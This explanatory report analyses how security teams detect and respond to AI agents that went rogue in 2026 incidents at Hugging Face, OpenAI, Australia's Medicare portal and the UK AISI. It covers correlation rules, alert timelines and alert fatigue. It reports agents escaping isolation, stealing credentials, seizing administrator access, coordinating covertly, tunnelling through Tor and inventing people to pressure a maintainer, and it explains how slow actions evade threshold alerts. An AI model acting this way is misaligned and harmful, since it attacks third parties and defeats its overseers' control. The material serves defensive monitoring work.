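| Control of the machine, 11 July, 19:53 | New container with access to the host's files | *The account that requested the container* | Copies of the agent's program across eleven machines |
| Entry to the internal network, 21:23 | Compromised machine joins the company's virtual private network (VPN) | A VPN key the agent had found | *The machine's first connections inside the network* |
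| Control of several clusters, 22:43 | Administrator access in several clusters | One shared credential with administrator rights it had received by mistake | *The source address of each request* |
| Internal systems and source code, 12 July | Connections to internal devices; a test code change | A VPN key for automated systems; an application with write access to code | Internal credentials in use from the outside sandbox |
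| Storage of stolen files, 11–12 July | Uploads to public repositories | *The accounts and tokens behind the uploads* | Uploads from 17:01 to 01:38; *the volume leaving each machine* |

Kaspersky and noze disagree about one of these traces. Kaspersky writes that the agent used a single key to register 181 devices on the VPN without raising an alert. According to noze, the key gave the agent access to 181 devices that were already registered. To detect the first, a SOC would look for a burst of registrations on the VPN server. To detect the second, it would look in network logs for one machine contacting many others.

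### Which combination justifies an alert

Many entries in the table would look normal by themselves. Backup and monitoring software sometimes needs a container with access to its host's files. New machines join a VPN every day, and services use shared service credentials in normal operation. Even the test code change looked like something a developer might submit.

Fortune also gives the example of cloud commands in "dry run" mode, which simulate an action without carrying it out. A rule that alerts on deleted systems would not detect them. But a dry run shows whether a credential has permission for the real action, so a series of them from a dataset worker deserves attention.

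At 19:53 on 11 July, a new container got access to its host's files. The compromised machine joined the VPN 90 minutes later, and 80 minutes after that the agent had administrator access to several clusters. A correlation rule for machines that receive such a container and then join the VPN within two hours could have raised an alert at 21:23, before the agent got the most powerful credential.

If the request for the container came from a dataset worker's account, a SOC could reasonably have alerted at 19:53 without waiting for the VPN. A worker that converts datasets has no obvious reason to request access to the machine it runs on. This rule needs only the action and the permission, but both must be in the same record.

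It is easy to write these rules after reading the timeline. Whether they would work in practice depends on how often the same events happen innocently. Suppose a company creates 12 such containers a day and 24 of its machines join the VPN. A rule that matches the two events by time alone, within two hours, would find about 24 pairs a day by chance:

12 containers × 24 machines × (2 hours / 24 hours) = 24 pairs

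If the company has 500 machines and the rule requires both events to involve the same one, the number falls to 24 / 500, or about one chance pair every three weeks. The calculation assumes the events are unrelated. A newly installed machine might have both events in its first hour, so the SOC would also have to exempt planned installations.

Kaspersky recommends an alert whenever an internal machine's credential appears outside the company. It expects few false alarms but gives no measurements. The table has an example from 12 July, but by then the agent had been an administrator for hours.

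Alerts from decoys need less correlation. Lee suggests planting fake credentials and systems, because agents struggle to distinguish them from real ones. No legitimate program uses a fake credential, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder. An agent that tries every key it finds would be especially likely to try a fake one.

### Joining keys and how they fail

In the example with 500 machines, the machine's name is the joining key, the value that two records must share before a SOC treats them as related. Four keys are useful for agents:

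- A session identifier connects an instruction with the tool calls that follow.
- A token identifier connects a permission with the requests that used it. The log should contain an identifier for the token and not the token itself.
- A workload identifier names the container, machine or program that acted.
- Time connects records that have nothing else in common.

The session is usually the best key for correlating the actions of a company's own agents because it can be traced back to the instruction. Hugging Face couldn't use sessions during the attack because they were at OpenAI, so it had to rely on tokens, workloads and time, each of which can be misleading.

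Shared credentials make several actors look like one, as with the shared API keys described earlier. The credential that gave access to several clusters on 11 July belonged to an internal connector, a service that links other systems. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes it as a single credential shared by the whole service. A search for that credential would return the connector's normal requests along with the agent's.

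According to noze, the agent also found a key for signing tokens and could then create valid ones itself. The company's token system would have no record of issuing these tokens. That missing record could be a good basis for an alert, because a service should never receive a token that the system didn't issue. To check this, the SOC has to log both the issue and the use of every token.

Short-lived machines have the opposite effect and make one actor look like many. Hugging Face describes sandboxes that each started from scratch, with the agent rebuilding its tools and carrying on each time. A rule that counts failures per address would restart at zero with each new sandbox. Addresses are also reused, so one that belonged to the agent's container at 20:00 might belong to a harmless program at 20:10. A SOC therefore needs to record when each container started and stopped, which machine it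 ran on and what launched it, and save this before the container disappears.

The number of attackers depends on whose records are used. Hugging Face writes about "the agent", but Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's side of the attack, describes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. The number hardly affects containment, because revoking a stolen credential stops every agent that uses it, but it matters more to an analyst who wants to know whether all the intruders have gone.

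Clock differences are a problem when investigators match individual actions. At one action every 11 seconds, a clock that is a minute wrong could shift a match by about five actions or make a result appear to come before its cause. Investigators usually correct for this by finding an event that both systems recorded. If the sandbox's log shows the agent sending a distinctive file at 20:00:00 and the platform's log shows it arriving at 20:00:47, the clocks differ by about 47 seconds, less the time the file took to travel. An investigator would repeat this with several events, since some clocks drift. A one-minute error has almost no effect on the VPN rule, because its window is two hours.

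Some investigations may benefit more from better records than from more computing power. According to Tech Trenches' summary, *Beyond Success Rate* found that extra computation improved models' results on attack exercises but didn't have the same effect on SOC investigations, which depended more on using tools carefully and finding the right telemetry.

### What a common trace identifier adds

A SOC can create a joining key in advance by giving every request an identifier that each program passes to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs, traces and metrics, has one identifier for a whole operation (the TraceId) and another for each step (the SpanId). Programs that support OpenTelemetry can include both identifiers in their log entries.

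This could help with the sales agent from the earlier example, which opened personnel files while six salespeople had requests running. If each request started its own trace and the file service logged the trace's identifier, an analyst could find the request that led to the files without comparing timestamps. The trace would break at the first program that didn't pass the identifier on. Agents using the newest version of MCP especially need tracing because that version no longer has a session identifier.

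In *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, an engineer who writes as knightmare (2026) proposes attaching five kinds of record to the trace: the model and its version, the tool and the policy decision about it, the program that ran, the network connection, and the token's issue, use and revocation. Together they would fill all three columns of the table above, but the list is one blogger's suggestion. OpenTelemetry's two identifiers only show that steps belong together, so a company still has to record which permission allowed each step.

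The post gives package installation as an example of a useful join. Coding agents install software constantly, but an installer that contacts an unapproved address for the first time is worth investigating. Because tracing is an ordinary engineering tool, a team can start without buying a special product for agents.

It also advises against copying whole prompts and secrets into the telemetry. A team can instead store a hash of a tool's arguments, a short code that is always the same for the same arguments. This protects the data but limits what an analyst can detect. If a purchasing agent sent a request to the wrong division, as in the TraceAegis tests, the analyst would see only an unreadable hash. A company could keep the full arguments for a few sensitive tools in a separate store with tighter access.

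An outside attacker's requests won't include a company's trace identifiers unless the attacker copies them. If a company's own agent always sends one, a request without it might mean that someone else is using the agent's token. This could have been a clue in a theft like Drift's, but only if Salesforce had received and logged the identifiers.

### Whether Elastic's existing rules cover the attack

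Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint software, claims that its existing rules cover the types of behaviour in this attack. It matches each stage to rules that customers can switch on, and lists about 50 in total. The rules mainly cover four outcomes: a worker starts a shell or a downloader, a program collects credentials, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, or a program contacts an unusual destination.

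The claim is plausible for much of the table. Elastic has rules for containers with access to their host's files, for rapid reads of many stored secrets and for a cloud token used from several addresses. Hugging Face acknowledges that the agent used mostly familiar techniques, so rules written for human intruders should apply to many of them.

Other rules on the list fit less well. Eight have "GenAI" in their names, and most of these look for a known AI tool opening sensitive files or contacting strange websites from the monitored computer. At Hugging Face, the model ran elsewhere and its commands came through a dataset worker, so these rules would probably not have fired. They are more relevant to a company that monitors its own coding agents.

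The rules also depend on logs, and Elastic recommends collecting process records from the worker machines, the audit log of Kubernetes (the software that manages the containers) and Amazon's record of cloud activity. A company that collected only the process records might detect the worker's strange behaviour but could miss the use of stolen credentials elsewhere.

Elastic's Attack Discovery uses a language model to correlate alerts and combine them into one description of an attack. Elastic demonstrated it on a replay of the intrusion, built from public reports and mock data. The demonstration shows that the product can piece together an attack whose stages Elastic already knew. The replay didn't include Hugging Face's normal activity, which might also have triggered the same rules.

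Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage and says the post is a checklist, not a replay of Hugging Face's telemetry. These limits matter because matching a rule to an attack doesn't measure how well the rule detects it. In the hypothetical company above, a rule that alerts on every container with access to its host's files would raise about 360 alerts in a 30-day month. If an attacker triggered one more, the rule would catch the attack, but its precision would be about 0.3%.

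Some signs could help analysts rank those alerts. Elastic lists commands that an agent repeats seconds after they have succeeded, skilled steps followed by malformed ones, and searches that contain the names of test tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, has a similar list that includes parallel activity and invented log entries. Elastic recommends using these signs only as context, since a faulty script can also repeat itself.

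Hugging Face's monitoring had already connected the signals, so more rules would not have fixed the failure that Kaspersky and Tech Trenches describe. If Elastic's rules had fired that Saturday evening and sent their alerts to the same queue, the agent might have had just as much time.

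## Time from first warning to action in three incidents of 2026

Hugging Face's alert didn't reach anyone in time, and OpenAI, whose agents attacked it, had a similar problem. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about those agents on 27 June, two weeks before they got into Hugging Face, but the company didn't shut the tests down for good until 20 July. Two other incidents from the same summer have records detailed enough to compare. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. In the other, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted against real people and organisations.

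The delays had different causes. Detection fails if no monitor flags the activity and no person notices it. Interpretation fails if someone notices the activity but misjudges it. Escalation fails if the information doesn't reach the people who can act on it, and notification fails if nobody tells the victims promptly. Faster software can help with detection, but it's less clear how it can help with the other three.

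The dates for OpenAI's tests come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The Medicare portal dates come from emails and messages tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The UK dates come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A dash means no published account gives a date.

| | OpenAI's tests | Medicare portal | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
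| First sign | 8 May: an agent tries to break into an internal service | 18 June: an agent enters the portal | 25 July: first out-of-scope activity |
| Alert | 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | None known | Morning of 28 July |
| Human attention | Around 26 May, then after each alert | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia on 11 September | Within minutes |
| Correct interpretation | 20 July | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia on 15 September | Within the same hour |
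| Containment | From 20 July | — | Within an hour of the alert |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | Before 4 August |

The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June UTC, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. The later Australian dates are in local time.

### The alert of 27 June

The June alert was for a port sweep, in which one machine tries the connection points of others to see which respond. Intruders often do this early in an attack. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to the vulnerability test that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that the agents were using an internal software package service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

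Detection had worked, and the responders had found the source. The test's purpose makes their decision easier to understand, because a port sweep can look like normal work for an agent told to find vulnerabilities. The messages are harder to explain as normal work, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. A faster alert would probably have led to the same decision, because the responders would have had the same evidence, just a little sooner.

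Around 26 May, another internal team had already seen an agent exchanging messages through the same service, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone in security. If the on-call staff had known about the internet access, they might have judged the attempts to reach other parts of the network to be more serious.

This suggests a failure of interpretation, perhaps made worse by poor escalation. OpenAI says part of the difficulty was that unexpected behaviour by an agent doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. A security analyst may see a high-traffic test, while a researcher who studies model behaviour may be more worried that agents have started to cooperate without permission.

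### The repair of 5 July

The package service failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity, and monitoring raised another alert the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI put a rebuilt service online, blocked the vulnerable functions and told the software's maker about the flaw.

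The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents had again left their test environment by just after midnight on 8 July, and they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

The repair was quick for a software flaw, but it left the agents and their tasks largely unchanged, and the agents found another way out. The responders on 27 June knew about the messages at least eight days before the repair, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

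Automation would have made little difference here, because the responders acted within a day of the alert. OpenAI lacked someone who knew about all three observations (the internet access in May, the messages in June and the administrator account in July) and had the authority to keep the tests off until the company understood the agents' behaviour. There was time to hold a meeting, since six days passed between the second alert and the first breach at Hugging Face.

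### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The attacking agents were OpenAI's own, but neither company is known to have made that connection until three days later.

Unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions triggered the alert on 19 July. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, and at first nothing connected the two. The discovery was partly luck, because this alert would not have fired if the agents had stopped after 13 July, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect its own tests.

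On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside provider. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's internal package server and the same outside storage account. The shared credentials, server name and storage account were enough to link the cases, and a SOC can use values of this kind as joining keys.

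OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first found the server name. If Hugging Face had found it by 17 July, the two companies could have made the link that day by comparing their findings. Software can match such values in seconds, but someone first has to decide to exchange them, which is unusual in a routine customer enquiry.

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six containers that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents used for messages. OpenAI also blocked the test from running. The wider clean-up took longer. OpenAI reported that the related models were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

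This stopped the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended a week earlier.

### AISI's hour and the days before it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, the anonymity network that the Drift attacker also used. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run of the test, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

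That hour is counted from the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July, so by then it had gone on for about two to three and a half days. AISI eventually counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a project maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

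AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Better automation could have shortened this delay and might also have caught agents that left fewer traces. This agent used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, and AISI had deliberately given it open internet access. If it had kept to ordinary connections, the monitoring might not have flagged anything that morning.

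The response was probably fast because Tor traffic is hard to mistake for the download of a testing tool, and a malicious change to a public project has few harmless explanations. It probably also helped that the alert reached the people running the test, who could read what the agent had done and stop it. The timing may have helped too, since OpenAI had announced its own incident on 21 July and AISI's staff therefore had good reason to take strange traffic from a test seriously.

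Stopping the runs didn't remove what the agents had left on the internet. One agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents had found and used them. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove this material and notify the users involved. AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. It told GitHub before then, but doesn't say how long before. Some of the material could therefore have stayed online for days after AISI contained its own systems.

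These times come from AISI itself. It found no evidence of real-world harm in its own investigation and plans an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

### The Medicare portal: 54 days unseen, 30 days unreported

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending as part of an internal OpenAI test. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the Medicare site it retrieved public and non-public data, listed internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

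Services Australia didn't notice the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). One likely reason is that the agent needed no account or password, so there was no suspicious login to find. An alert for unexpected files created on the server by a public reporting page might have caught it. The attempts at the other institute were also a possible clue, but only for someone who could see both agencies' logs.

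OpenAI found the access by reviewing the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which fits the internal record that Information Age dates to 12 August at the latest. Neither organisation knew about the access for 54 days. This was the longest detection delay in the three incidents and the one that automation could have shortened most, because OpenAI evidently had the agent's records all along but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour.

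OpenAI took another 30 days to tell Services Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and didn't mention the breach. The article doesn't establish that Altman knew about it.

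Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning and checked the details afterwards. It had done roughly that in July, when it contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials. Hugging Face, however, was already investigating and had people ready to answer, whereas no one at Services Australia was expecting a call. While OpenAI checked, the flaw presumably stayed open to anyone else who found it.

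When OpenAI did report the breach, it emailed an address where the public can send tips about security flaws. The message arrived at 02:42 on Thursday 10 September. Reuters, as relayed by Infobae, says that staff check the mailbox once a day, but they first saw the message at 14:12 on Friday, almost 36 hours later. Thursday's check apparently missed it. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, so analysts were on duty the whole time.

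The agency began checking the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, with help from its penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. By then it had started to strengthen the system. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the flaw nine days after the email.

Staff seem to have treated the email as an ordinary tip, where the first step is to check whether the flaw is real. But OpenAI had also written that one of its models had already used the flaw to read files, so the email was a report of a break-in, and the urgent question was what the intruder had taken. The email's subject, a "security vulnerability", and the mailbox it was sent to both made it easier to mistake for a less urgent tip.

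A simple mail rule forwarding messages from AI companies to the operations centre might have saved a day and a half. It would not have shortened the 30 days before OpenAI wrote, and it could have had only a limited effect on the week that followed. Those delays depended on who was responsible for the message at each stage and whom they had to tell.

### OpenAI's changes, applied to its own timeline

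OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The decision on 27 June is partly defensible, because a port sweep during a hacking test is ambiguous. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the responders had found a takeover of an internal service and had evidently connected it with the agents, since they revoked the agents' credentials.

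OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down before they act and of their tool calls. The monitoring used to concentrate on internal coding agents but now also covers training and tests of the company's most advanced models. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff of a worrying result within 30 minutes, and to page them at any hour for the most severe ones. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

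The pause rule could have changed the outcome on 27 June, depending on what counts as a false positive. The alert was correct, because the port sweep did happen. But the responders had an explanation for the sweep, and an analyst could easily have recorded it as "expected test activity" and closed the case. OpenAI is therefore right to also define triggers in advance. Its planned list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs, and the responders had evidence of such coordination in the agents' messages.

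The change most relevant to the 7 July restart is a plan to specify who may approve restoration after an incident. The plan also covers decisions to pause tests and notify affected outsiders. It doesn't require faster software, though OpenAI is also developing tools that would let responders halt all tests of a given type at once.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It doesn't describe how it tested this or how many false alerts the system raises. OpenAI also improved its searches after studying this incident, so detecting it is weak evidence that the monitoring would detect the next one. A page a day or two before the breach would still have come more than a week after the alert of 27 June, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than the extra page.

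In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that real-time monitoring had already helped. According to Infobae, he said that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way, and that this allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. The monitoring may partly explain that speed, since fresh records are probably easier to verify than two-month-old ones. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI spent 30 days deciding and checking after it found the access, and an earlier alarm doesn't by itself shorten that step.

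Australia intends to make such notices compulsory. The government's rapid review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report AI safety incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prime Minister Albanese has accepted all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that disclosure was still voluntary and that they would welcome a reporting duty, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters.

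The government's announcement gives no deadlines, and much will depend on when the reporting period starts. If it starts once a company has confirmed the facts, OpenAI's month of validation could still be legal. A 48-hour limit counted from the internal record of 12 August would have required notice by 14 August, 27 days earlier than the actual notice. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked.

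## Alert fatigue: how many alerts agents add and what reduces them

The monitoring that OpenAI added after the summer's incidents should give earlier warnings, but it will probably also produce more of them, and a SOC has limited time to read them. Alert fatigue is the decline in analysts' attention and decision quality when they receive more alerts than they can examine. Researchers have studied it mainly for alerts about people, devices and programs. There is much less evidence on alerts about AI agents, and one widely repeated figure exists in two conflicting versions.

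### Alert fatigue before agents

SOC analysts interviewed for a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues described false-positive rates approaching 99%, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026). They also felt that they made worse decisions when false alerts kept coming. Analysts typically cope by suppressing whole groups of alerts, skimming for high severity, and trusting whatever severity score a tool assigns. An attacker can then hide among the alerts that nobody opens.

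The 99% figure is an impression from interviews. Yang and colleagues, whom Dhananjeyan and U also cite, counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in one working SOC. About 0.01% came from true attacks, which would be 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. Whether that 49% counts as false depends on the definition. If a rule flags encoded commands and an administrator runs one, the rule has worked, but an analyst still has to read the alert.

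Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define alert fatigue through three quantities:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious.
- The uninvestigated rate is the share of all alerts on which nobody makes a decision.
- The decline in decision quality is an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus the accuracy later on, or ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t).

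A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these three measures exceeds the limit it can tolerate. The first measure is unusual because it counts the analyst's mistakes rather than the detector's. An analyst who correctly closed a thousand false alerts would have a rate of zero, so only the other two measures could capture the wasted work.

The same survey covers 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts, only a few of which tested a method in a working SOC. Most of the alert correlation studies it compares in detail used public benchmarks or simulations. A method can therefore have excellent published results even though no one knows how it performs with analysts in a working SOC.

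### CrowdStrike's 2.5 times

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes "significant growth" in the detection leads that agents trigger and puts these leads at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones. The 2.5 is thus a ratio between current volumes, not growth rates. However, CrowdStrike's press release of 3 August says the leads are growing at 2.5 times the human rate. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* also presents the figure as a comparison of growth, reporting that CrowdStrike found risky behaviour by agents to be growing 2.5 times as fast as that by humans.

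The two versions can describe very different situations. Suppose people trigger 1,000 leads a month and agents trigger 100. If leads from people grow by 10% and leads from agents by 25%, agents' leads are growing 2.5 times as fast, but agents still trigger only 125, compared with 1,100 from people. In the report's version, agents would already trigger 2,500 leads for every 1,000 from people.

The report's version is probably the right one. CrowdStrike's web page for the report also uses 2.5 to compare volumes, and CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike* gives 2.5 AI signals for every human one. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's threat intelligence and hunting operations, told CyberScoop that agent-driven behaviour had "surged past human triggers". Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) dates the ratio to the first quarter of 2026. The data are CrowdStrike's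 own, so outsiders can't check them.

The correct figure, a ratio of 2.5, applies to detection leads, not alerts. A detection lead is a sign of possible trouble that CrowdStrike's software flags for its threat hunters to assess. The company handles more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. The ratio among notifications could be quite different.

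"Risky behaviour" is also too strong a description. CrowdStrike says in a blog post that the extra leads make it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI-driven behaviour, so some of them presumably come from agents doing their normal work. Meyers takes the ratio as a sign of how widely companies use AI. The ratio would be more useful alongside the number of actions. If agents ran ten times as many commands as people and triggered 2.5 times as many leads, each command by an agent would be a quarter as likely to trigger one.

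Agents also create work that alert counts don't include. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent acts outside its job, 38% of respondents wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it. An approval request takes someone's attention just as an alert does. Logging takes no one's time at first, but the action may never be reviewed.

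### The base rate with 10,000 sessions a day

Neither CrowdStrike's ratio nor Uber's published breakdown of its review queue shows how many alerts a company's agents would add. The calculation below uses assumed traffic to illustrate what that number depends on. Its results are not Uber's production rates.

A company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which one is malicious. The detector catches two thirds of malicious sessions, so it raises a correct alert on two days out of three. Its precision is:

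precision = (malicious sessions × recall) / (malicious sessions × recall + harmless sessions × false positive rate)

One detector in Uber's benchmark wrongly flagged 34 of 260 harmless tasks, about 13%. At that rate, Uber would get about 1,300 false alerts a day.

Uber's own detector flagged none of the 260, which, as noted earlier, doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of getting through 260 harmless tasks without an error is (1 − f)^260, or about 5% when f is 1.15%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the rate could therefore be as high as 1.15%, or about 115 false alerts a day. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of tests.)

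The table is based on an assumed 15 minutes per alert. The security vendor Elastic estimates that an analyst needs at least that long to investigate and close an alert that its software can dismiss.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1,300 | 0.05% | 325 hours |
| 1.15% | 115 | 0.6% | 29 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
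| 0.0067% | 0.7 | 50% | 20 minutes |

So even if a detector makes no errors on a benchmark, fewer than 1% of its alerts might be correct, and reading all of them might take nearly four analysts. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 15,000 harmless sessions. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 45,000 harmless sessions with no false alerts.

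Axelsson described this effect, the base-rate fallacy, in intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and it applies unchanged to agents. The result depends heavily on assuming that one session in 10,000 is malicious. If the SOC also wants alerts for exposed passwords and policy violations, perhaps one session in 100 would warrant an alert. With a false positive rate of 1.15%, about 37% of alerts would then be correct. Exposed credentials were common in Uber's queue, which may help explain why its analysts judged 34% of it to be true positives.

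### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting, first proposed in 2018, lets analysts avoid reviewing every alert separately. In its usual form, the SIEM scores each alert, adds up the scores for each user or machine, and notifies an analyst only when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 100 points within 24 hours. A sales agent's account signs in from a new address (40 points), reads an unusual number of records (40) and gains a new credential (30). A SOC might not have time to investigate any of these events by itself, but together they total 110 points, so an analyst would receive all three as one case.

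One company that uses risk-based alerting reported cutting its alerts by 80%, and another reported that its false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) call this evidence anecdotal and present what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of the method.

Their version leaves out the total and the threshold. It scores each alert in light of the others around it and puts the alerts in order, so analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. The score combines five measures:

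- Severity is the level that the rule's author assigned.
- Accumulation is the number of alerts from the same machine or address within about a minute.
- Variety is the number of different rules that the machine or address triggered within about an hour.
- Rarity is higher if the same type of alert seldom occurs within a day.
- Aperiodicity is higher if that type occurs at irregular times, because scheduled jobs tend to cause false alerts at regular ones.

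The team tested the measures on eight datasets of labelled alerts. Seven came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from 44 servers at a real company, where the researchers carried out a simulated attack during normal business. They chose the weights for each dataset from the results on the other seven, to avoid tuning the method on its own test data.

Their main metric, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In the table, the first column of results is the published average. The other two columns are averages of the published scores, one for the four datasets in which attacks caused under 30% of alerts and one for the four in which they caused more.

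| Ranking by | All eight datasets | Attacks under 30% of alerts | Attacks over 30% of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Accumulation | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Variety | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Rarity | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Aperiodicity | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| All five combined | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The split matters because attacks cause only a tiny share of alerts in a real SOC. In one dataset, the attack caused 98% of alerts, so the rarity measure ranked them near the bottom. Uetz and colleagues conclude that rarity and aperiodicity did not perform significantly better than chance. These measures may do better in a SOC with few attacks, but four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, and two of the eight have fewer than 200 alerts each. Variety and the combined score did best where attacks were less common.

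In one dataset of 9,186 alerts, 44 are true. Analysts who read only the top 10% of the combined ranking would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 if they ranked the alerts by severity. But the top 10% still contains about 919 alerts, so fewer than 5% of the alerts they read would be true.

The method also needs little computing power. It scored 413 alerts a second, or about 35.7 million a day, on one processor thread of a desktop computer. Uetz and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a language model for triage should first show that it ranks alerts better than this method does.

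### Slow attacks and agents that look busy

An attacker can stay below a threshold by waiting between actions. If the three events on the sales agent's account happened two days apart, its total would never exceed 40 and no analyst would be alerted. Some companies also add up scores over seven or 30 days, which would catch this case but gives harmless alerts more time to accumulate. Uetz and colleagues didn't test windows longer than a day because most of their datasets were too short.

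They accept that an attacker could leave long gaps between steps but point out that one step often triggers several rules at once. A ranked list would still include the alerts from a slow attack, although they might be too far down for anyone to read.

Fast attacks are also a problem, because the best results depend on the alerts that come after an event as well as those before it. With a one-hour window, the SOC has to wait 30 minutes for a final score, so measures with one-day windows would need 12 hours. On 11 July the agent at Hugging Face acted about once every 11 seconds, so it could have taken about 160 more actions in half an hour. If the ranking uses only earlier alerts, the average AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.75. Uetz and colleagues consider this drop manageable, but 0.75 is barely better than the 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

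The researchers describe no AI agents in any of their eight datasets, and the results may well differ for agents. A coding agent may start a shell, download packages and read configuration files within minutes during normal work. If each step triggers a different rule, the variety measure will put the agent near the top of the list. Accumulation could have a similar problem, because an agent stuck in a loop could produce hundreds of alerts in a minute. Jared Phipps, whose company JetStream sells software to control agents, told IT Brew that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop than carrying out a grand attack.

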